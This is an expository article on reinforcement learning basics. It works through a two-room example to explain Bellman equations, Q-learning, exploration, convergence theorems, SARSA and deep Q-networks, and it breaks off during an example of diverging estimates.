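# Reinforcement learning basics: Q-learning, policy gradients, deep networks and the problem of specifying reward

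## States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards behaviour that earns a larger total, without being shown the right moves. Researchers have used the approach to train programs that play backgammon, Go and video games, to control robots, and more recently to adjust language models.

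Reinforcement learning grew out of two lines of research. One is dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s to plan a sequence of decisions by working out the value of each situation. The other is the psychology of animal learning, in which Edward Thorndike proposed in 1911 that animals tend to repeat responses that are followed by satisfaction. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, trace the field's name to this psychological research, where "reinforcement" means an event that makes a response more likely to recur. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, credit Chris Watkins with fully joining the two lines in 1989.

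### The agent and its environment

The agent is the learner that chooses actions, and the environment is everything that responds to those actions. At each step, the agent observes a state, which is the information about the situation that the next outcome depends on, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The agent picks actions according to its policy, usually written π, which gives the probability of each available action in every state. If the policy puts all the probability on one action in a state, the agent always takes that action there.

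Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, even though they are inside the robot's body. So does the calculation of the reward. The agent may know exactly how the reward is calculated, but it must not be able to change the calculation, because the reward defines the task.

Suppose an agent is in a building with two rooms. In room A it can "take", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, or "go", which gives a reward of 0 and leads to room B. In room B it can "finish", which gives a reward of 5 and ends the run, or go "back", which gives a reward of 0 and returns it to room A. A run from start to end is an episode. The rooms are the states, the policy is a choice of which action to take in each, and every reward is known.

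Reward and value differ even in this tiny environment. "Take" gives an immediate reward of 1, and "go" gives none. Value is the reward the agent can expect to collect in the long run, and "go" usually has a much higher value because it can lead to the 5. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists confusing the two as the first practical pitfall. The environment provides rewards directly, but values have to be estimated, which is most of the work in reinforcement learning.

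### How it differs from supervised learning

In supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, a program studies examples with the correct answers attached, such as images of handwritten characters labelled with the right letter. A reward gives much less information. Barto and Dietterich compare it to the signal bars on a mobile phone when someone is walking around in search of reception. The bars show how good the present spot is, but not where the best spot is or even which way to walk. Someone looking for a name in a telephone directory can stop on finding it, but someone looking for the better of two spots has to try both. A reinforcement learning agent therefore needs exploration, which means trying actions that do not look best at present in order to learn about them, and it loses some reward by doing so.

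Feedback may also come late. A chess program typically receives a reward of 0 after every move until the last, and then 1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss. If it wins after forty moves, the reward does not show which of them contributed to the win.

A supervised learner usually trains on examples from a fixed source, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data, since its actions determine which states it sees next. Barto and Dietterich illustrate the difference with a program that learns to steer a car by copying an expert driver. The expert never lets the right wheels leave the road, so the training examples include no such situation. If a small error by the program takes the wheels off the road, it has no training examples to guide it. A program that is right 99.99% of the time on the expert's roads can therefore still crash. An agent that learns from its own driving does meet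 those situations, and the resulting penalties train it to keep away from the edge. It can also surpass its human teachers. Experts changed how they play certain backgammon positions after studying a program trained by reinforcement learning.

### Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, define it as a tuple, that is, an ordered list of ingredients:

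(𝒮, 𝒜, P, r)

Here 𝒮 is the set of states and 𝒜 is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the reward for doing so. A discounted process also has a discount factor γ, which determines how much less a reward is worth when it is delayed.

In the two-room example, every probability in P is 0 or 1. Sutton and Barto's recycling robot shows the general case. The robot collects empty drink cans, and its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or, when the charge is low, return to its base and recharge. A search on a low battery has some probability of leaving the charge low and some probability of running the battery flat, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot and it receives a reward of −3. The designer does not tell the robot whether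 to risk the search. The best choice depends on the probabilities and on how many cans a search brings in.

The process is "Markov" if, given the present state and action, the probabilities of the next state and reward don't depend on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on what the state includes, not as a restriction on the world. Suppose "take" gave its reward of 1 only if the agent had never visited room B. The name of the room would then no longer be enough to predict the reward, so "room A" would not be a proper state. Splitting it into two states, "room A, B not yet visited" and "room A, B visited", restores the condition.

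If the state is defined well, the agent does not need to remember the past. Belomestny and colleagues note that a policy could use the whole history of an episode, but that this brings no improvement, because some policy that uses only the current state does as well as any. In many real tasks the agent sees only part of the state, and then memory does help. For example, a single frame of a video game does not show which way a ball is moving.

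### Return and discounting

The agent is supposed to maximise its total reward, not the next one. The return G is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by it once more. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in room A, goes to B and finishes has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If it wanders back to A once before finishing, the 5 arrives two steps later and the return drops to 0.9³ × 5, or about 3.65.

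Discounting keeps the return finite when a task has no natural end. Without it, an agent that earns 1 at every step forever and an agent that earns 2 would both have infinite returns, leaving no way to prefer the second. With γ below 1, the rewards of 1 add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

Discounting also gives the agent a reason to reach rewards sooner. An exercise in Sutton and Barto describes a robot that receives +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot doesn't get any better at escaping, because an escape after ten steps and an escape after ten thousand both give the same return of 1. A discount factor below 1 or a small penalty for each step would fix this.

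The choice of γ is therefore part of the task, because it can change which behaviour is best. From room A, taking the money gives a return of 1, and going to B to finish gives 5γ. Going to B is better when γ is above 0.2, and taking the money is better when γ is below it. With γ = 0.9, an agent would walk through as many as fifteen rooms to reach the 5 rather than take the immediate 1. Sutton and Barto give a similar puzzle without an end, in which one loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and another gives 0 and then 2. The first loop is better when γ is below 0.5, and the second is better when γ is above it.

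### State values and action values

Since chance may affect both the environment and the policy, the same state can lead to different returns on different occasions. What matters for decisions is the expected return, the average over all the possibilities weighted by their probabilities. Two functions record it:

- The state value Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows policy π.
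- The action value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards.

The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. Both kinds of value depend on the policy. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with golf, where every stroke earns a reward of −1 and the value of a spot on the course is minus the number of strokes still needed. In their example, the tee has a value of −6 for a player who uses only a putter and −3 for a player who chooses clubs well and needs two drives and a putt.

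The same thing happens in the two rooms. Let the agent toss a fair coin in each room to choose its action, with γ = 0.9. Half the time in A it gets 1, and half the time it moves to B, so

V(A) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 × V(B)

V(B) = ½ × 5 + ½ × 0.9 × V(A)

Solving these two equations gives values of about 2.04 for A and 3.42 for B. Under this policy, "go" has an action value of 0.9 × 3.42, or about 3.08. That is more than the 1 for "take" but less than the 4.5 that "go" is worth to an agent that always finishes once it reaches B.

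### The Bellman equation

Q∗(s, a) is the highest action value that any policy can achieve. An agent that knew Q∗ would not need to plan. It could pick the action with the largest value in each state, because that value already includes the rewards from all later steps. The Bellman equation provides a way to find Q∗ without trying every policy, by relating each value to the values one step later.

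The derivation starts from the return. Every term after the first contains at least one factor of γ, so taking that factor out leaves

G = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + γ²r₄ + …)

and the bracket is simply the return from the next step on. Today's return is the next reward plus γ times tomorrow's return. Now take expectations. The expected return from action a in state s is the reward r(s, a) plus γ times the average value of the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that acts as well as possible will choose the best action in whichever state it reaches, so each of those states is worth the largest of its own action values. The Markov property matters here, because it guarantees that the best continuation from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. Putting these together gives

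Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q∗(s′, a′)

where the sum Σ runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available in s′. A state that ends the episode has value 0.

For the two rooms with γ = 0.9 this gives four equations. The two that end the episode are immediate: "take" is worth 1 and "finish" is worth 5. The others refer to each other:

Q∗(A, go) = 0 + 0.9 × max(5, Q∗(B, back))

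Q∗(B, back) = 0 + 0.9 × max(1, Q∗(A, go))

An agent that goes back can collect at most the same 5 later, at a discount, so "back" is worth less than 5. The first maximum is therefore 5, and "go" is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The second maximum is then 4.5, and "back" is worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. The table shows these values next to those for a very impatient agent.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows | Q∗ when γ = 0.9 | Q∗ when γ = 0.1 |
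|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | take | 1 | end | 1 | 1 |
| A | go | 0 | room B | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| B | finish | 5 | end | 5 | 5 |
| B | back | 0 | room A | 4.05 | 0.1 |

With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to "go" and then "finish". The pointless action "back" has a high value only because the agent can still recover from it. With γ = 0.1, an agent starting in A does best to take the reward of 1.

When an action's outcome is random, the only change is that we average over the possible outcomes. Suppose the door to B sticks half the time, leaving the agent in A with no reward. If x is the new value of "go", then x = 0.9 × (½ × 5 + ½ × x), so x is about 4.09.

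Larger problems are too hard to solve by inspection, but a computer can solve them by repetition, using a method called dynamic programming. It starts with all four values at 0 and, in each round, applies the right-hand side of the equation to every action at once. After one round "take" is 1, "finish" is 5 and the others are still 0. After the second, "go" is 4.5 and "back" is 0.9. The third round raises "back" to 4.05, and after that nothing changes. Information about the 5 moves back one step per round.

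If γ is below 1, the procedure always converges to a single answer. Belomestny and colleagues prove this for a fixed policy by comparing two sets of guesses. If the guesses differ by at most d anywhere, they differ by at most γd after one round, because the rewards cancel and an average of differences cannot exceed the largest of them. The gap therefore shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The same argument works for Q∗, since taking a maximum cannot widen the gap either. It fails without discounting. In the two-room example with γ = 1, values of 7 for both "go" and "back" satisfy the two equations, each justified by the other, although no sequence of actions yields 7.

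### When a table is not enough

Solving the equation exactly requires knowing the probabilities and rewards, which are usually unknown. Q-learning avoids this requirement by estimating the values from experience. An exact solution also requires a manageable number of states. Backgammon has about 10²⁰, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of 2018. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, a problem Bellman named the curse of dimensionality. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) therefore limits exact solutions to low-dimensional problems. Larger problems require replacing the table of values with a formula that has adjustable numbers, usually a neural network.

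A neural network is a function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights are the network's parameters, and changing them changes the function it computes. To train the network, one chooses a measure of error and computes its derivative with respect to each parameter, which is how fast the error rises as that parameter increases. The list of these derivatives is the gradient. A gradient step moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, by subtracting its derivative times a small number called the step size. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the derivatives efficiently in one backward pass through the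 layers.

An example with a single parameter w shows how a step works. Let the estimate for "finish" be 2w, with w = 1 at the start, so the estimate is 2 when it should be 5. The squared error is (5 − 2w)² = 9, and its derivative with respect to w is −4(5 − 2w) = −12. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.6 to 1.6, the estimate becomes 3.2 and the squared error falls to 3.24. With a step size of 0.5, w would jump to 7 and the estimate to 14, much further from 5 than before. Another reason for small steps is that a network has far fewer parameters than there are states, so a change that corrects the estimate for one state also moves the estimates for many others. Sutton and Barto point out that removing the whole error on each example in turn would never reach a balance between the errors on different examples.

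## Q-learning with a table of values

The calculations so far used the rules of the two rooms, but a learning agent starts without them. It has to try "finish" to observe the reward of 5 and "go" to observe the move to room B, and it observes only one outcome per try. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in his 1989 thesis, lets such an agent estimate Q∗ from these tries alone. The agent keeps a table with one number for each pair of a state and an action (four numbers for the two rooms) and updates one of them after every step.

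### Waiting for the return, or using the next estimate

One way to learn a value is to wait and see. A Monte Carlo method runs an episode to its end, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action, and moves the estimate for that action towards the total:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (target − old estimate)

The learning rate α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target, which here is the observed return. With α = 0.5, the estimate moves half the distance. Chance affects most returns, so a single one is weak evidence, and a smaller α makes the estimate average over more of them.

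Temporal-difference learning keeps this formula and changes the target. After one step the agent has seen the next reward but not the rest of the return, so it fills in the rest with its current estimate for the next state, discounted by γ. This is bootstrapping, the use of one estimate to update another. For state values, the bracket in the formula then becomes the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

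The error is positive when a step turns out better than the estimate implied and negative when it turns out worse.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a journey of 30 minutes. Five minutes later, the driver reaches the car, sees that it is raining, and now expects 40 minutes in all. The highway is fast, but a slow truck then delays the driver, and the journey takes 43 minutes. A Monte Carlo learner waits until the driver is home and then moves the first estimate towards 43. A temporal-difference learner moves that estimate towards 40 as soon as the driver reaches the car.

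Updating one estimate from another can make better use of the same data than waiting for the final return. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, a learner sees eight episodes. One starts in state X, moves to state Y with a reward of 0 and ends with another 0. The other seven start in Y and end at once, six with a reward of 1 and one with 0. Y was followed by a 1 in six cases out of eight, so its value should be 0.75. A Monte Carlo method gives X a value of 0, because the only return seen from X was 0. Temporal-difference learning, run over the same episodes until its values settle, gives X a value of 0.75, because X led to Y. The Monte Carlo value exactly matches the return seen from X, but the temporal-difference value should predict new episodes better. If the states are Markov, what happens in Y doesn't depend on whether the learner arrived from X.

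Early estimates are wrong, however, and bootstrapping passes their errors on. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, describe a trade-off in how many real rewards a target includes before it falls back on an estimate. Including more rewards reduces the effect of the estimate's error, but makes the target vary more because it adds up more random terms. Sutton and Barto report that temporal-difference methods usually learn faster in practice when outcomes are random, although nobody had proved this in general when they wrote.

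### The Q-learning update

Q-learning applies the idea to action values. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent makes this change:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

- Q(s, a) is the current estimate for the action just taken. No other entry in the table changes.
- r is the reward that the agent has just received.
- max Q(s′, a′) is the largest estimate among the actions available in the new state, or 0 if the episode has ended.
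- γ discounts that estimate by one step.
- The whole bracket is the temporal-difference error, and α is the share of it that the agent corrects.

The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, except that it uses the one state that followed instead of averaging over all the states that could have. The agent doesn't need to know the probabilities of those states, because the environment produces each one with the right frequency, and over many tries the samples average out to the sum in the equation.

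This shortcut depends on storing action values. In the equivalent equation for state values, the maximum is outside the average, so an agent would need to know the average outcome of every action before it could pick the largest. In the equation for Q∗, the maximum is inside the average, so a single sample is enough. Jaakkola and colleagues rely on this in their analysis, which treats Q-learning as dynamic programming with samples in place of averages.

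### The two rooms, starting from zero

All four estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the agent repeats the same episode of "go" followed by "finish".

In the first episode, "go" gives no reward and leads to room B, where both estimates are 0. The target is 0, so Q(A, go) stays at 0. "Finish" then gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. The error is 5 − 0 = 5, and adding half of it raises Q(B, finish) to 2.5. In the second episode, "go" leads to room B again, where the best estimate is now 2.5. The target is 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, so Q(A, go) rises halfway from 0 to 2.25, which is 1.125.

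| Episode | Target for "go" | Q(A, go) afterwards | Target for "finish" | Q(B, finish) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.125 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 3.375 | 2.25 | 5 | 4.375 |
| 4 | 3.94 | 3.09 | 5 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 4.49 | 4.45 | 5 | 5.00 |

The estimates approach 4.5 and 5, the values from the Bellman equation. "Go" earns no reward itself, and its estimate rises only because the estimate for room B has risen first. Information about the 5 therefore moves backwards, as it did in dynamic programming. If the reward came after ten actions instead of two, the estimate for the first action would not change until the tenth episode.

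A Monte Carlo method would learn faster at first, because the first episode's return of 4.5 from "go" would immediately raise Q(A, go) to 2.25. But if, after the third episode, the agent went to B, returned to A and then took the reward of 1, the return from "go" would be only 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. A Monte Carlo update would then lower the table's estimate from 2.25 to 1.53, because the return includes the later detour. Q-learning would still raise it to 3.09, as in the fourth row of the table, because its target uses the highest estimated action value in B, whether or not the agent takes that action.

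### Why the agent has to explore

In the worked example, somebody else chose the actions. The obvious rule for an agent choosing its own is to be greedy, which means always picking the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the estimates start again at zero, so that "take" and "go" are tied, and the agent happens to try "take" first. It receives 1, and Q(A, take) rises to 0.5. "Go" is still at 0, so the agent keeps choosing "take", and the estimate rises to 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards the correct value of 1. Because the agent never enters room B, it never discovers that its estimate for "go" is wrong, and it receives 1 in every episode when it could have a return of 4.5.

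Greedy agents often fall into this trap. Sutton and Barto tested action rules on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with a single state and ten actions whose rewards were noisy. The greedy rule earned a reward of about 1 per step, when the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first samples of the best action were disappointing and it never returned to that action.

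The most common remedy is ε-greedy exploration. With a small probability ε the agent picks at random from all available actions, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1, an agent stuck on "take" still chooses "go" in one episode out of twenty on average. If it finishes on its first visit to B, Q(B, finish) becomes 2.5. The next time it chooses "go", the estimate for "go" rises to 1.125, which is more than "take" can reach, so "go" becomes the greedy choice from then on. The agent takes about forty episodes on average to make this switch.

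Random actions lower the agent's return even after it has learned the best actions. In the two rooms, such an agent has an expected return of about 4.28 from room A if ε stays at 0.1, compared with 4.5 without exploration. In Sutton and Barto's test, the agent with ε = 0.1 never picked the best action more than 91% of the time. An agent with ε = 0.01 improved more slowly but would have eventually overtaken it. A designer can get some of the faster early learning and some of the better later performance by starting with a high ε and lowering it.

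Another remedy is to start with estimates that are far too high. If all four begin at 10, one "take" lowers that estimate to 5.5, and a greedy agent then prefers "go", which is still at 10. Each action looks attractive until the agent has tried it enough times to correct its estimate. Even-Dar and Mansour proved in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning* that a greedy agent with sufficiently high initial values reaches a nearly optimal policy. Sutton and Barto regard the method as a useful trick with a limited range, since the exploration it causes is temporary and does not resume if the environment changes.

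### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to Q∗ with probability 1, for a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1. Their theorem has four further conditions:

- The rewards are bounded, so that no reward is ever larger in size than some fixed number.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
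- The learning rates lie between 0 and 1, and for each pair of state and action they satisfy α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞, where α₁ is the rate at the first try of that pair, α₂ the rate at the second, and so on.
- The agent stores the estimates in a lookup table, with a separate entry for each pair.

The greedy agent that always takes the 1 violates the second condition. Watkins and Dayan admit that this condition is strong, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one, since an action the agent has stopped trying might be better than it looked. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, point out that the condition on the learning rates already implies the second condition, because a finite number of rates below 1 cannot have an infinite sum.

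The conditions on the two sums rule out opposite mistakes. If the rates shrink too fast, the estimates stop moving before they reach the correct values. With rates of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to only 1, Q(B, finish) would rise from 0 towards 5 but never get past 3.56. If the rates don't shrink enough, the estimates never settle. A constant rate of 0.5 did no harm in the worked example because nothing there was random. If the door to B stuck half the time, "go" would be worth about 4.09. Even if the estimate reached that value exactly, the next try at a rate of 0.5 would move it to 3.89 if the door stuck and to 4.30 if it opened. Rates of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on meet both conditions, because their sum grows without limit while the sum of their squares stays below 1.

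The lookup table matters because correcting one estimate leaves the others unchanged. Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge with other ways of storing the values, which include neural networks.

The theorem also holds for γ = 1 if every episode is certain to end whatever the agent does. The two-room example does not meet this condition, because an agent could alternate "go" and "back" forever.

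### The proof as a card game

Watkins and Dayan proved the theorem by constructing a second decision process entirely from the agent's past experience. Each step the agent has taken can be pictured as a card that records the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the learning rate. The cards are stacked in order with the newest on top, and a card with the initial estimates is at the bottom.

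The player starts in some state with the whole deck and chooses an action. The player removes cards from the top until finding one that records that action in that state, then tosses a biased coin whose probability of heads is the learning rate on that card. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for an earlier match. If the player reaches the bottom card, the player receives the initial estimate for that state and action, and the game ends.

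The first half of the proof shows that the best expected return in this game equals the Q-learning estimate. After three episodes of "go, finish", the deck holds three cards for "finish", each with a learning rate of ½. A player who chooses "finish" in room B collects 5 from the top card with probability ½, from the second with probability ¼ and from the third with probability ⅛. Otherwise, with probability ⅛, the player reaches the bottom of the deck and gets 0. The expected reward is 5 × ⅞ = 4.375, which is also the value in the table.

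The same holds in general because, when the agent adds a card, the player replays it with probability α, and it is worth r + γ max Q(s′, a′) according to the older cards. With probability 1 − α, the player discards it and uses the old deck, where the action is worth the old Q(s, a). The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is the Q-learning update.

The second half shows that the game comes to resemble the real environment as the deck grows. For any action in any state, the chance of replaying a card that leads to a particular next state is a weighted average over the observed transitions. Under the two conditions on the learning rates, this average converges to the true probability, and the average rewards converge in the same way. The game must end when the cards run out, while the real process might not. But a player with a deep enough deck will almost certainly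 make many moves before getting near the bottom, and discounting makes later rewards almost negligible. The best returns in the game therefore approach the best returns in the environment, and the estimates approach Q∗.

Jaakkola and colleagues objected that this construction works only for Q-learning and obscures Q-learning's connection to the general theory of learning from noisy samples. Their proof uses the same argument that shows dynamic programming converges. The expected target of an update has an error of at most γ times the largest error in the current table, and shrinking learning rates average out the noise around that expected value. The proof covers a broader family of algorithms, including temporal-difference methods for predicting state values.

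### How long it takes

A convergence theorem describes only the limit, so an agent could satisfy all the conditions and still have a useless table after a billion steps. The theorem also does not cover the rewards the agent collects while learning. An agent that always chooses actions at random meets the conditions if its environment keeps returning it to every state, so its estimates converge even though its behaviour never improves.

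The learning rate strongly affects how fast Q-learning converges. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, compared two kinds of schedule that both meet the theorem's conditions. With a rate of 1/t at the t-th step, the time to converge can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the agent looks. With a rate of 1/t^ω, where ω is between ½ and 1, it grows only as a power of 1/(1 − γ).

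An example with a single room shows why. Its only action leads back to the same room with a reward of 0, so the true value is 0, but the estimate starts at 1. Each update multiplies the estimate by 1 − (1 − γ)α, so the error shrinks slowly when γ is near 1, and more slowly as the learning rate α falls. With γ = 0.99, halving the error takes about 7 × 10²⁹ updates at a rate of 1/t, about 700,000 at 1/t^0.8, and 100 at 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t), which falls more slowly when γ is closer to 1.

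Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, settled how well Q-learning can do with good rates. They assumed rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that supplies a fresh sample for every state and action in each round. To bring every estimate within a distance d of the truth, the number of samples that Q-learning needs in the worst case is of the order of

|𝒮| |𝒜| / ((1 − γ)⁴ d²)

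leaving out logarithmic factors, where |𝒮| and |𝒜| are the numbers of states and actions. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000.

Q-learning can need a number of samples proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, while the best possible method needs only 1/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.99, that is about a hundred times as many samples as necessary. Li and colleagues constructed a process with four states and two actions on which Q-learning is that slow, so the gap is not due to loose analysis. They attribute it to the maximum in the update, which tends to select estimates that are too high by chance. Methods that first estimate the probabilities and then plan with them achieve the best scaling, as does a modified Q-learning with less noise in its updates. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites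 the gap as the known shortfall of the standard algorithm.

Real agents have no such simulator, and their exploration changes as their estimates change. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, analysed an agent that mixes random actions with a rule that favours actions with higher estimates, where the probabilities change smoothly with the estimates. They assumed only that some policy can get from every state to every other. The number of steps grows as 1/d², as it does with a fixed exploring policy, but depends more heavily on how much the agent explores. Unlike a fixed policy, the agent's behaviour improves while it learns. Their proof doesn't cover ε-greedy exploration, where a tiny change in the estimates can abruptly switch the preferred action, and they knew of no analysis that gave a convergence rate for it.

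### SARSA and the cliff

Q-learning is an off-policy method, which means that the policy it learns about can differ from the policy that gathers the data. The agent can explore in any way, but the maximum in the target always assumes greedy actions from the next state on. Watkins and Dayan note that the data need not come from one continuous run, so a piece of experience can start in a different state from the one where the previous piece ended.

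SARSA is a close relative that learns on-policy, about the same policy that gathers the data. Its name comes from the five items that it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where a′ is the action that the agent actually chooses in s′, whether it is the best one or not. In the wandering episode from earlier, the agent went to B and then chose "back", whose estimate was 0. Q-learning raised "go" from 2.25 to 3.09, but SARSA would lower it to 1.125. If the agent keeps exploring with ε = 0.1, the SARSA value of "go" is about 4.45 instead of 4.5, because it includes the cost of the occasional mistake in B.

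In the two rooms, that difference is too small to change which action is best, but Sutton and Barto designed their cliff-walking task so that the difference does change it. An agent must cross a grid from a start square to a goal by moving up, down, left or right, with a cliff along the edge between the two squares. Each step has a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and both methods explore with ε = 0.1.

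Q-learning finds the values of the shortest route, which runs along the edge of the cliff, while SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning's route is better for an agent that never acts at random. But during the 500 episodes of the experiment, the Q-learning agent still takes a random action one time in ten, which sometimes sends it over the cliff. SARSA therefore collects more reward per episode once the initial learning is over.

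The detour reduces the expected penalty. The agent moves at random with probability 0.1, and beside the cliff one random move in four goes over the edge, so each step there has a 2.5% chance of a fall. A fall carries a penalty of 100, which averages to 2.5 for every step along the edge. Walking one row further away adds only two steps to the whole journey, for a total penalty of 2. SARSA's estimates reflect the danger of falling because its targets include the agent's own random moves, while Q-learning's targets leave that danger out.

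The right answer depends on whether exploration will stop. If a designer trains the agent in a simulation and then switches exploration off, the route along the edge is best. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, describe the opposite case, a robot in a dangerous environment that has to keep exploring for as long as it operates. In their three-state example with γ = 0.9, going right from one state is worth 75.8 without exploration, and going left is worth 74.9. When the agent explores half the time, going left is better, at 58.8 against 58.6.

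SARSA and Q-learning converge to the same values if exploration fades gradually. Singh and colleagues proved that SARSA converges to Q∗ under conditions like those for Q-learning, provided that the policy also becomes greedy in the limit. The agent must therefore explore less over time, but slowly enough to keep trying every action in every state. An ε-greedy agent can do this by setting ε to c/n on its n-th visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1. The chance of a random action then falls towards zero, but the sum of those chances is infinite, so the agent keeps taking random actions indefinitely.

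## Replacing the table with a neural network

A table of action values works for two rooms but not for a video game played from the screen. The agent in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) receives four grey images, each 84 by 84 pixels, or 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. If each number can take 256 values, there are 256²⁸²²⁴ possible inputs, or about 10⁶⁷⁹⁷⁰. Even if every pixel were pure black or white, there would be about 10⁸⁴⁹⁶.

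Each game displays only a tiny fraction of these images, but the agent would still rarely meet exactly the same input twice. It trained on 50 million frames of each game, about 38 days of play. In that time it would fill at most 50 million entries in a table, most of them based on a single try. If the ball then appeared one pixel further left than ever before, the table would have no estimate for that screen.

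A neural network replaces the table with a formula, Q(s, a; θ), where θ stands for all the network's parameters. The network in the 2015 paper has about 1.7 million parameters, however many screens there are. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that learning about one state then also changes the estimates for similar states, including screens the agent has never seen. This generalisation makes large problems manageable, but it also removes the independence between entries that the convergence theorem for Q-learning relies on.

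### The loss and its moving target

The natural measure of error, or loss, for this network is the average squared temporal-difference error:

L(θ) = average of [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

The average is over the transitions in the agent's data, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. A gradient step treats the target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ), as a fixed number and moves only the estimate towards it:

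θ ← θ + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ) − Q(s, a; θ) ] × derivative of Q(s, a; θ) with respect to θ

Here α is the step size, which absorbs the factor of 2 from differentiating the square. The table is a special case in which every entry is its own parameter. The derivative is then 1 for the entry being updated and 0 for all the others, so the formula becomes the Q-learning update.

In supervised learning, the label on an image of a handwritten 7 stays the same throughout training. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) contrasts such fixed labels with its own targets, which depend on the network's weights, θ. Every gradient step changes θ and therefore the targets for the next step. The update is therefore not the gradient of any fixed objective, as *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (2026) notes. Small enough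 steps along the full gradient of a fixed objective steadily reduce the error, but without such an objective there may be no quantity that each step is sure to reduce.

Differentiating the target as well is difficult because, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, the correct derivative contains the product of two averages over possible next states. Estimating that product without bias takes two independent next states from the same state and action, but an agent playing through a game sees only one before the game moves on.

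### How estimates can grow without limit

A textbook example with a single parameter shows what can go wrong. The formula gives the first of two states a value of w and the second a value of 2w. The first state always leads to the second, which ends the episode, and both steps have a reward of 0. Both true values are therefore 0, which the formula represents exactly when w is 0.

Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and start with w = 1. Suppose the agent trains only on the first transition. The target for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, but the estimate is 1, so the error is 0.8 and w rises by 0.1 × 0.8 to 1.08. That also raises the second state's value, from 2 to 2.16. The next target is therefore 1.944, and the error has grown to 0.864. In general, the error is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w, and the update is

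w ← w + 0.1 × 0.8w = 1.08w

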